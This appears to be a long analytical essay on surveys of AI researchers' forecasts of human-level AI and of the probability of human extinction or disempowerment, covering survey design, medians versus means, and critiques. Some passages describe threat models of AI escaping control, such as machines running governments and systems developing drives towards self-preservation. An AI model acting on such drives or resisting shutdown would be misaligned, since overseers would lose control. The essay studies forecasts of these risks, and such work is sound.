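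A rough calculation shows why this check is fairly convincing. Suppose the NeurIPS and ICML authors had not changed their views at all and still gave HLMI a 40% chance by 2047 (a made-up but plausible figure for the 2022 curve). For the whole sample to average 50%, the other 42% of respondents would have had to give

(50% − 0.58 × 40%) / 0.42 ≈ 64%.

A difference of 24 percentage points between the old and new venues would have been hard to miss. But the check can't show whether those two conferences had the same kinds of authors in both years. Each survey drew on papers from the previous year, and a conference can attract different researchers as the field grows.

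The mix of respondents could also have changed within the same venues. The biggest known difference is by region. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. When curves are averaged, the date for a mixed group always falls between the dates for its parts. So with the 2023 gap, going from a sample in which nobody had studied in Asia to one in which everyone had would move the date by only 11 years, less than the actual shift of about 13. A more realistic change of 20 percentage points in the share who had studied in Asia would move it by roughly two years. The regional gap was much wider in 2016, so a change in the mix could have had a larger effect on comparisons with that survey.

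Unmeasured differences between the two years' respondents could still matter. Excitement about ChatGPT may have made enthusiasts keener to take a survey about the future of AI. If so, respondents' other answers would probably have become more enthusiastic too, but several did not. In both years the median respondent thought there was about an even chance that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within 30 years of HLMI was 60% both times. Medians of round numbers can hide modest changes, but a large influx of enthusiasts would probably have moved them.

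That leaves a real change of opinion as the most likely explanation for most of the jump. The main evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 caused it is the timing. The date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though that period included GPT-3 (an earlier OpenAI language model) and large advances in image generation and protein structure prediction. Researchers may have expected about that much progress by 2022 and changed their forecasts only when later progress was faster than they expected. Many specialists may also have paid little attention to language models until ChatGPT let them try one on their own problems.

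Answers to another question support this explanation less than one might expect. Respondents said whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The share who chose the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023, so it rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date jumped. However, one year of unusual progress is a small part of a long career, and a breakthrough in language models may do little to speed up work in planning or robotics.

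It is harder to tell whether researchers were responding to what the new systems could do or to the excitement around them. Temporary excitement should have faded as the novelty wore off, but the ESPAI date moved another five years earlier by December 2024. Grace and colleagues report that the median date for general AI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, also moved earlier, from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. This is only moderate evidence that researchers were reacting to the technology itself, because excitement can last for more than two years, and survey respondents and Metaculus forecasters follow the same news.

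The 2024 shift is smaller and came with a lower response rate, so a change in who answered could more easily explain it. However, the forecast moved earlier even though one known problem with the sample would probably have pushed it later. Portfolio reports that, according to the 2024 survey team, frontier companies have published less and less at the six venues. If researchers at these companies expect HLMI sooner than academics do, as the interviews by Field and colleagues suggest, the survey would include fewer early forecasts each year.

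## The probability researchers give to human extinction or disempowerment

In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the median probability that respondents gave to AI causing human extinction or something comparable rose from 5% in the 2023 wave to 10% in the 2024 wave. The mean rose less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. These figures come from one of four questions that AI Impacts asks about the worst outcomes, and the answers depend somewhat on which question people get.

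### The four questions

Everyone gets the question about the long-run value of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Each person also gets one of three questions that begin "What probability do you put on" and ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts varies the cause and the time limit:

| Question | Outcome | Assumes HLMI exists | Cause | Time limit |
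|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Yes | HLMI | None ("in the long run") |
| General | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No | "Future AI advances" | None |
| Control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No | "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None |
| Hundred-year | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No | "Future AI advances" | "Within the next 100 years" |

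To be consistent, a respondent shouldn't give a higher probability on the control question than on the general one, because losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction (people could also use it to design a weapon that kills everyone). The same limit applies to the hundred-year question, since a catastrophe within a century would also count under the general question. The value question should probably get the highest answers, because it assumes HLMI will exist and "extremely bad" could include outcomes such as endless mass suffering, in which people neither die out nor lose power as a species.

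The next table gives the results. The figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues and AI Impacts. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, except for the pooled median, which comes from smartmania.cz's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

| Question | Wave | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 2016 | – | 5% | – | – |
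| Value | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Value | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| General, control and hundred-year pooled | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

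In 2023, 41% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within a century, and 47% did when the question had no time limit. The small difference suggests that respondents place most of the risk in the next hundred years. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* also called it far-fetched that much of the risk comes later than that.

Respondents gave higher answers to the control question than to the general one, although the control question covers fewer cases. The gap between 51% and 47% in 2023 could be due to chance, but the medians differed in the same direction in 2022. Naming a specific cause may make a catastrophe easier to imagine. Some people may also have misread the question as asking how likely extinction is *if* humans can't control AI, which would get a higher answer.

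The value question had the lowest mean answer in 2023, 9%, when it should have had the highest. The mean for the general question was 16.2%, even though the people who answered it had also answered the value question. The answer format may explain much of this. Respondents to the value question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which made them consider the other four and may have made them reluctant to give 60% or 80% to a single one. That would lower the highest answers, and so the mean, while leaving the median at 5%.

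The same commenter also suggested that some people might think severe disempowerment would be good, for example because they expect machines to govern better than humans. These people could consistently give disempowerment a high probability and an extremely bad outcome a low one. But this could explain the whole gap only if respondents thought that nearly half of the risk they reported on the general question wouldn't be extremely bad, which is hard to believe.

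### Extinction is not the same as disempowerment

Humanity could be permanently disempowered with billions of people still alive. For example, machines might run every government and company, with no way for people to take back control. AI Impacts included such outcomes because it wanted to cover anything that would effectively be the end of humanity.

Nobody knows how the answers divide between extinction and disempowerment. A respondent who answers 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment, or the reverse. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's main limitations and sees some evidence that the share for extinction is low. Some respondents wrote in other kinds of catastrophe when they had the chance, and AI researchers often seem more worried about problems other than extinction. AI Impacts also suggests that the two words may bring different causes to mind, such as an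 engineered virus for "extinction" and a gradual handover of decisions to machines for "disempowerment".

Grace and colleagues suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes people imagined on the value question involved extinction or similar disempowerment, because the answers were close to those on the other three questions. The medians are close, but the means, 9% and 16.2%, are not. Even if they were, this would only show that people had similar catastrophes in mind on all four questions, not how many of those catastrophes were extinction.

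Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which Karger and colleagues asked only about extinction, by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%, and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The experts' 3% is lower than the 5% on the ESPAI's hundred-year question, which is consistent with part of the ESPAI figure being disempowerment. But the tournament had so few AI experts that the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%, and they were not a sample of conference authors. The tournament therefore can't show how much of the ESPAI figure is extinction and how much is disempowerment.

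AI researchers' 10% estimate is for human extinction or disempowerment, so it is not the chance they give to AI killing everyone. A survey could measure that by asking for the probabilities of extinction and disempowerment separately.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

On the general question in 2023, the mean answer was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. The lower half of the answers must have averaged between 0% and 5%, so the upper half must have averaged between about 27% and 32%.

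The answers ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. About one respondent in twenty therefore answered 70% or more, and their answers account for at least 3.5 points of the 16.2% mean. No low answer can balance out one of these, because an answer can't be more than five points below the median of 5%. In the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, the median and the mean both fell in the 40–60% range, so answers could be far above or far below them.

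Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. Suppose ten engineers inspect a bridge, and nine of them give it a 1% chance of collapsing this year while the tenth gives it 91%. The median is 1% and the mean is 10%. The median better describes what a typical engineer thinks, since none of them gave an estimate near 10%. But a driver who has no idea which engineer is right should treat the chance of collapse as 10%, because there is a one in ten chance that the pessimist is right.

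The median of 5% describes the middle AI researcher surveyed in 2023, while the mean of 16.2% is more useful to a government that gives every respondent's view equal weight and wants a single probability for planning. But the mean counts a careless high answer as much as a careful one. If 10% of respondents had typed 50% to mean "no idea" and would have said 5% after some thought, correcting their answers would lower the mean to 11.7%.

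The share of respondents above a threshold avoids some of these problems and shows disagreement that can't be seen in either average. In 2024, 51% of respondents to the three pooled questions gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If those below 10% averaged 3%, and those between 10% and 25% averaged 15% (both guesses), the top 26% must have averaged about 50% to produce the reported mean of 18.2%.

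Language models' estimates of the risk vary much less than researchers' do. When Kauk put the general question to 241 models in November 2026, the median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. He does not treat the answers as independent judgments, since they probably reflect what people have written about the risk, including the results of expert surveys.

### Optimists who see a serious risk

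In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Of all respondents, 64% gave some probability to both extremes.

Most of the respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance were optimists. Optimists made up 68% of all respondents, and 48% of them gave it that much, which is about 33% of all respondents. The total share who did so, including non-optimists, was 58%. The two views are consistent, just as a patient can expect an operation to succeed and still think there is a 5% chance of dying from it.

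The same beliefs can produce a cheerful headline or an alarming one, depending on the survey question. The Cybernews poll in October 2026 produced both. Playtech reports that 48.5% of respondents expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run, while only 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. But according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, more than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century. Someone who gives an 80% chance to a good result and a 10% chance to catastrophe would count as optimistic on the first question and worried on the second. The poll had only 103 respondents, so each percentage could be off by nearly ten points, and a "catastrophe" may be much less severe than extinction. The poll therefore can't show whether opinion has changed since the last ESPAI wave.

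The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023. The median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys.

The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome, however, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. With samples this large, chance is unlikely to explain the fall, but a change in who answered could explain much of it. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered the value question, compared with nearly everyone in 2023. If the other 179 would all have given an extremely bad outcome less than 10%, the share of 2022 respondents giving it at least 10% would have been 36% instead of 48%, slightly below the 38% found in 2023. They probably would not all have answered that way, but the real fall could be much smaller than it looks even if some would have given 10% or more.

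### The lower figure from 2019

Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019 about how good or bad the outcome would be, and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was only 2%. The other medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for on balance good, 16% for more or less neutral and 10% for on balance bad. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that 11% of respondents gave zero probability to a neutral or bad outcome, and says this could be a sign of overconfidence.

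The difference between medians of 2% and 5% reflects a sizeable difference in how many people saw a serious risk. Since the 2019 median was 2%, at most half of that year's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 5% or more, compared with 58% in 2023. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of at least eight percentage points between surveys of this size.

The lower figure in 2019 is more likely to reflect the wording of the question than a temporary drop in concern, though such a drop is possible, since the ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts points out that the 2019 survey changed many of the ESPAI's questions, including the definition of HLMI. The 2019 definition is easier to meet, and machines that meet the ESPAI's stricter one would presumably be harder to control. The same person could therefore answer 2% in the 2019 survey and 5% in the ESPAI without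 changing their mind.

The definition can't be the only factor. Müller and Bostrom used an even weaker one, yet their overall mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was twice that of the 2023 ESPAI, probably because the surveys had different respondents.

### Why the median doubled in 2024

Many people answer in round numbers, so few choose a probability between 5% and 10%. As a result, the median stays at 5% until about half of the respondents answer 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%.

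In 2023, 47% of respondents to the general question answered 10% or above. If another 4% had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean would have risen by only 0.2 percentage points. A doubling of the median is therefore poor evidence that researchers have become twice as worried.

Pooling the answers to the general, control and hundred-year questions gives a better idea of how much changed. About 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, compared with 51% in 2024. This comparison assumes that the three questions went to similar proportions of respondents in both surveys. A four-point rise would not often happen by chance in samples this large, but it is modest.

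Rounding can't explain the whole rise in the mean, which was 2.1 percentage points on the general question. If about half of the 1,489 people were asked that question in 2024, and their answers were as spread out as in 2023, chance alone would produce a change at least this large about one time in twenty. So the 2024 respondents probably gave somewhat higher answers, though the evidence is not strong.

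Respondents may have given higher answers because researchers had changed their minds. The forecast date for HLMI also moved five years closer between these two waves, and someone who expects such machines sooner might think there will be less time to make them safe. But researchers do not seem to always become more worried about extinction when they expect faster progress, since the date had moved much further between 2022 and 2023, when the mean on the value question fell.

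A small change in who answered could also have produced the rise, especially as the response rate fell. If people as worried as Kestin and Soares's audience had replaced respondents with average views in 6% of the sample, the mean would have risen by about 2.1 points without anyone changing their mind.

As with the forecast dates, the best way to tell these explanations apart would be to compare the answers of people who took part in both waves and got the same version of the question each time.

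## Whether the answers are considered beliefs

When a researcher answers 5% to a question about human extinction, the data don't show whether she had held that view for years, formed it in the half minute she spent on the question, or had no view and typed a number to get to the next page.

A view that a researcher has held for years probably draws on what she knows about AI. A view she forms while answering the survey may draw on some of the same knowledge, but it will depend more on the question's wording and on whatever comes to mind first. If she enters a number just to finish the survey, we learn almost nothing from it.

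### Signs of a considered belief

Someone with a considered belief should give roughly the same answer when asked again, unless she has learned something in between. Rewording the question shouldn't change her answer much, her other answers should be consistent with it, and she should be willing to act on it.

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but AI Impacts drew a new sample each time. The median would have been just as steady if researchers had answered at random from the same distribution. Questioning the same people twice is more informative. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in their 2022 tournament did not materially change the views of specialists or superforecasters, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Those views seem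 to be real beliefs, or at least resistant to change. But people who sign up for months of argument about extinction are not typical of the conference authors AI Impacts surveyed.

The Harvard audience changed its views more easily. Kestin and Soares found a median of 70% after the event, up from the 40–60% range before it. Soares was there to argue for a high number, so he may have persuaded some of the audience.

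Question wording affects some answers more than others. The forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) depend heavily on whether respondents are given years or probabilities. Answers to the four questions about extremely bad outcomes agree more closely, with medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. However, all four questions ask for a percentage, so comparing them can't show whether asking for a percentage raises the answers.

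The forecasts for tasks and occupations are inconsistent with each other, but different people made them. The questions about catastrophe allow a better test, because nearly every respondent answered two of them. Anyone with the public data could check whether each person's two answers are consistent. Someone who gave 1% on one and 40% on the other probably had no settled view.

Willingness to act is the hardest sign of belief to use. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, a forum post, attributes the field's relative inaction to an unstated assumption that things go well by default. If that is right, some researchers who put the risk at 10% don't act as if they believed it. But the post gives only its author's impression of the field, and a researcher may believe in a 10% risk and do nothing because she thinks she can't change it. Bets, the usual way to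 test whether people believe the probabilities they state, don't help either, because nobody could collect the winnings after extinction.

### How much thought respondents had given the subject

AI Impacts asked people how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and gave an example with each of the five options. In 2023, 10.3% chose the top option, for which the example was that the subject is "a particular interest of mine". The example for the next option, "a lot", was having thought enough to have one's own views. The example for the middle option was reading something about the subject now and again.

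If the answer options are taken literally, respondents who chose the middle option or lower had not thought enough to have their own views, yet nearly all of them gave a probability of extinction or disempowerment. Even the 10.3% may have thought mostly about jobs or inequality, since the question covered all social impacts.

People who had thought little about the subject gave the same median, 5%, as all respondents. This supports AI Impacts' case against non-response bias, but it also raises doubt about whether the answers are considered beliefs, because 5% may partly be the number people give when something seems unlikely but they can't rule it out.

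The questions themselves may also lead respondents to worry about extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to answer. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. AI Impacts points out that half the respondents were asked about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before extinction was mentioned, even as an example. Comparing their later answers with the other half's would show whether mentioning extinction early makes much difference.

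### Percentages and odds

The best evidence that people overstate small probabilities comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament that Karger and colleagues describe. The institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, from any cause and from AI. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to answer in the form "1 in X".

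Before answering the follow-up, participants saw ten examples of probabilities in this format, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Percentage answer ÷ odds answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
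| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

If changing the format can make an answer 600,000 times smaller, at least one of the two answers is not a considered belief. Readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's post about the tournament, wondered whether the format might also explain AI experts' high estimates.

The experiment asked participants for odds instead of percentages and also showed them examples, some of them extremely unlikely events. Someone who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president may choose a number in the millions because such numbers are fresh in her mind. To separate the effect of the odds format from that of the examples, the institute would have to show some people the same examples as percentages, and ask others for odds with no examples or only common events.

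Both percentages and odds can influence the answers people give. On a percentage scale, respondents can choose any whole number from 1 to 100, but they have to type a decimal to go below 1%. With odds, one in a billion is as easy to type as one in a thousand. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for probabilities below 1%, but warns against asking readers to compare "1 in X" figures, because some think a larger X means a larger risk. That advice is about reading probabilities, and producing them may be even harder.

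People may also start with a phrase and then choose a number to match it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people interpret expressions such as "very likely" in different ways. If two researchers both think extinction is "very unlikely", one might type 1% and the other 5%, although they disagree only about what the phrase means.

The Forecasting Research Institute wrote in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people mostly treat tiny probabilities as zero, but give them too much weight when asked about them. If so, a survey about extinction will tend to produce answers that are too high.

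It doesn't follow that the odds answers are closer to the truth. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a very low estimate is suspect if the argument behind it is more likely to be wrong than the event is to happen. The full probability is

P(catastrophe) = P(argument sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed).

Suppose someone has an argument that puts the risk of AI-caused extinction at 1 in 30 million. She is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks the risk would be 1% if it were not. The chance that the argument is unsound and AI causes extinction is then 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000, which is already 3,000 times her estimate. To stand by 1 in 30 million, she would have to be far more than 99% sure of her reasoning about a technology that nobody has built yet. Few of the college graduates can have been that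 sure, so the odds answers don't look like considered beliefs either.

### AI Impacts' reply

In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace considers whether researchers who answer 5% mean something like 0.01% or less. She thinks this is unlikely to be a big issue, because someone whose real guess is 0.0001% and who feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally type 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good answer to the claim that people are rounding, but it doesn't address people who never had a number in mind and typed 5% because it sounded small.

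She also notes that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, and finds it hard to believe that all of these were also attempts to express a minuscule chance. If those answers were sincere, it would be odd for the true distribution to have many answers above 10% and hardly any around 5%. The public experiment doesn't refute this, because medians don't show what happened to the high answers. The median would still have fallen sharply if everyone in the lower half had switched to tiny odds and everyone in the upper half had kept their original answer.

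The argument supports the mean more strongly than the median. On the 2023 question about the long-run value of HLMI, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and 38% gave it at least 10%, so 20% answered from 5% to just under 10%. If slightly more than two in five of that group meant less than 5%, the true median was below 5%. On the general extinction question, by contrast, the mean of 16.2% would stay above 13% even if everyone who answered below 10% had meant zero.

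Grace also notes that the format effect is extreme, and that to her knowledge researchers have observed it only once. If it were common and people stuck to the lower numbers, she would expect people to lower their estimates after thinking about AI risk for long enough. But respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. This argument is only moderately convincing, because people who find the risk alarming probably keep thinking about it longer than people who quickly decide it is negligible.

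AI researchers work with probabilities more than most people do, so asking for odds instead of percentages would probably affect their answers less than it affected the public's. But even a much smaller effect could matter. If odds lowered researchers' answers by a factor of 100, a median of 5% would become 1 in 2,000. The obvious next step is to ask a random group of researchers to answer the extinction question in odds.

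### Field's survey of worldviews

Respondents may hold considered views even if they improvise the exact numbers. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked people how far they agreed with nine statements about AI and its risks. He e-mailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and got 111 responses. He also invited about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers from a fellowship he took part in. He reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% worked on AI safety. These percentages fit a total of 86 people rather than 111, which would mean that only eight were safety researchers.

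Field found two clusters of beliefs. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

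This is some evidence of coherence, since people who made up each answer separately would not produce such patterns. But the clusters reflect tendencies rather than fixed doctrines. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both statements. A person can consistently hold both views, but the views are compatible with a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe.

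Field also asked how well people knew various concepts. The AI safety concepts included instrumental convergence (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on), scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), and coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal to aim AI at what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed).

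| Concept | Field | Had never heard of it or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI safety | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI safety | 77% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | Machine learning | 43% |

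According to the abstract of Field's paper, only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The gap in familiarity between the two fields is also smaller than it appears, since more than 40% barely knew two of the machine-learning concepts.

People who knew the safety concepts were less likely to see AI as a tool. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. The safety researchers may also account for much of the pattern, since they know the terms from their work and rejected the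 claim that catastrophic risks are overstated far more strongly than academics or industry staff did. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and rejecting that claim was only 0.23, so a few unusual respondents could have produced much of it.

Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four short readings. Three were warnings about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that participants' worldviews are robust. The evidence for that is weak, because only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, and a few minutes with one excerpt might not change even a casual opinion.

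### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using the numbers

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more sweeping criticism. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, don't object to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. Their argument against basing policy on it runs roughly as follows:

1. A government that restricts people's freedom must justify the restriction to them. If it relies on a probability, it must be able to explain where the probability came from.
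2. A forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways: from past cases, from a theory, or from personal judgement backed by a good record.
3. No past cases are similar enough. Insurers can look at accidents among similar drivers, but animal extinctions and the industrial revolution tell us nothing about whether people will lose control of superintelligent AI.
4. No adequate theory exists. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with data on thousands of small impacts, but AI risk depends on technological progress and politics.
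5. Nobody can show a good record. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction, and ordinary scoring can't detect people who overestimate rare events.
6. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if the guessers share a bias. AI researchers may well share one, since many entered the field because they believe AI can change the world.

They conclude that policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' guesses and publish the totals. They also point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

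For the fifth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. Only about 1% of events are rare enough for this to matter, and the second forecaster's penalty on those is tiny, so their average scores barely differ. If the second forecaster's minimum is ε, telling the two apart takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under a common scoring rule, which is 100 million for a minimum of 1%.

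The same formula requires far fewer forecasts for the answers that matter most in the surveys of AI researchers. With a floor of 10%, it requires only about 10,000, which a large group could produce. The calculation is therefore a strong objection to anyone who claims to know that a risk is 1% and not one in a million, but a weaker objection to the idea of checking people who say 10%. The third premise is harder to answer, because even 10,000 good forecasts about other subjects might not show that someone can judge AI risk.

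The obvious reply is Grace's point that governments already rely on guesses, whether they speed AI up or restrict it. They would still be guessing if nobody stated a probability, but their guesses would be harder to criticise.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should choose policies that are worthwhile across a range of estimates, even if the risk is negligible. But they reject restrictions on AI development, partly because they think restrictions would probably increase the risk. As a reader commented under their essay, that is a judgement about the same uncertain future, and policies should also turn out well if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, and therefore say that reasons why forecasts might be too low are outside the scope of their essay. Someone who thinks a government also has to justify exposing people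 to danger will not accept the first premise in this one-sided form.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make people accountable because others can track who was right. Such tracking works for forecasts of AI progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also consider useful, but it can't work for forecasts of extinction.

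Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments could plan for AI risks without agreeing on how likely they are. Defence planners already do this when they prepare for an attack that is plausible and would be terrible. Sarma and colleagues add that an official who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Surveys that ask for the overall probability of extinction have this problem, because they don't specify what precautions to assume. Two researchers who want opposite policies could both answer 5%, one because she expects governments to act in time and the other because he thinks no action is needed.

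### Forecasts and evidence of doubt

The answers are useful as forecasts only if they are at least roughly accurate. The format experiment, the small share of respondents with a particular interest in the subject, and the lack of any record to check are all reasons not to rely on a figure such as 5% or 10%. An official who used such a figure directly in a cost-benefit calculation would be claiming far more knowledge than most of the respondents had.

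Grace also uses the answers as evidence against the claim that people who work in AI are confident it is safe. For this purpose, the answers can be much less carefully considered. Suppose a town asked the engineers at its chemical plant whether the plant could explode, and most said "maybe 5%, I've never really looked into it". The town shouldn't base insurance premiums on that 5%, but it also couldn't claim that the engineers were confident the plant was safe.

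The format problem could still affect this use. If most researchers would answer 1 in 30 million when asked for odds, and would stand by that number after seeing both of their answers, many of them would be confident after all. Field's results give some reason to doubt that they would, because his respondents rated their agreement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which doesn't require estimating a probability. Even the academics in his sample gave an average rating of 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5.

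## Panels that question the same experts repeatedly

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) draws a new sample for each wave and asks mainly about events decades away, so it can't track how individual experts change their minds or test how accurate their forecasts are. A panel can do both if enough members keep answering and some of the forecasts can be checked soon.

### What a panel adds and what it costs

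In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how much AI would affect society by 2040. The answer scale put credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. But about 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by that much. Surveying a different sample each time would have revealed only the small average rise. The closest earlier equivalent was the small group of researchers that Zhang and colleagues recontacted in 2019.

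Questions that resolve soon also let the organisers reward accuracy. They can use a scoring rule that gives people no reason to exaggerate, such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Someone who believes an event is 70% likely but states a probability of *q* expects a penalty of

0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*².

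This is smallest when *q* is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.21, and stating 90% gives 0.25.

Over time, the scores show who forecasts well. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The institute plans to identify the panel's most accurate members and see what they expect in the long run, though skill at short-term forecasts may not carry over to long-term ones.

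The main drawback of a panel is attrition, which Wagner, Leissou and colleagues (2026), in *Best Practices for Reducing Attrition in Longitudinal Studies of Aging*, define as the loss of participants after recruitment. If AI sceptics drop out sooner than enthusiasts, the panel's average forecast will move earlier even if nobody changes their mind. Comparing only people who answered both times avoids this problem, but those people may not be typical of the original panel. In LEAP, the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4% between the second and third. The 264 people who answered both times are about two-thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who had completed at least one of the first three waves.

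Repeated questioning can also change the people who answer. After a year of forecasting AI progress, a panel member has probably thought about it far more than most of her colleagues. LEAP lets members compare their forecasts with other people's and, as questions resolve, see how accurate they were. This probably improves the forecasts, but it makes them a worse guide to what experts outside the panel think.

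### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A forerunner of the panel was the institute's tournament on existential risk, which ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the plan was for the specialists to contribute knowledge and the superforecasters to contribute skill, so that the two groups would come to agree on good forecasts.

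After months of argument, the AI experts and superforecasters had barely changed their views. The median AI expert still gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%.

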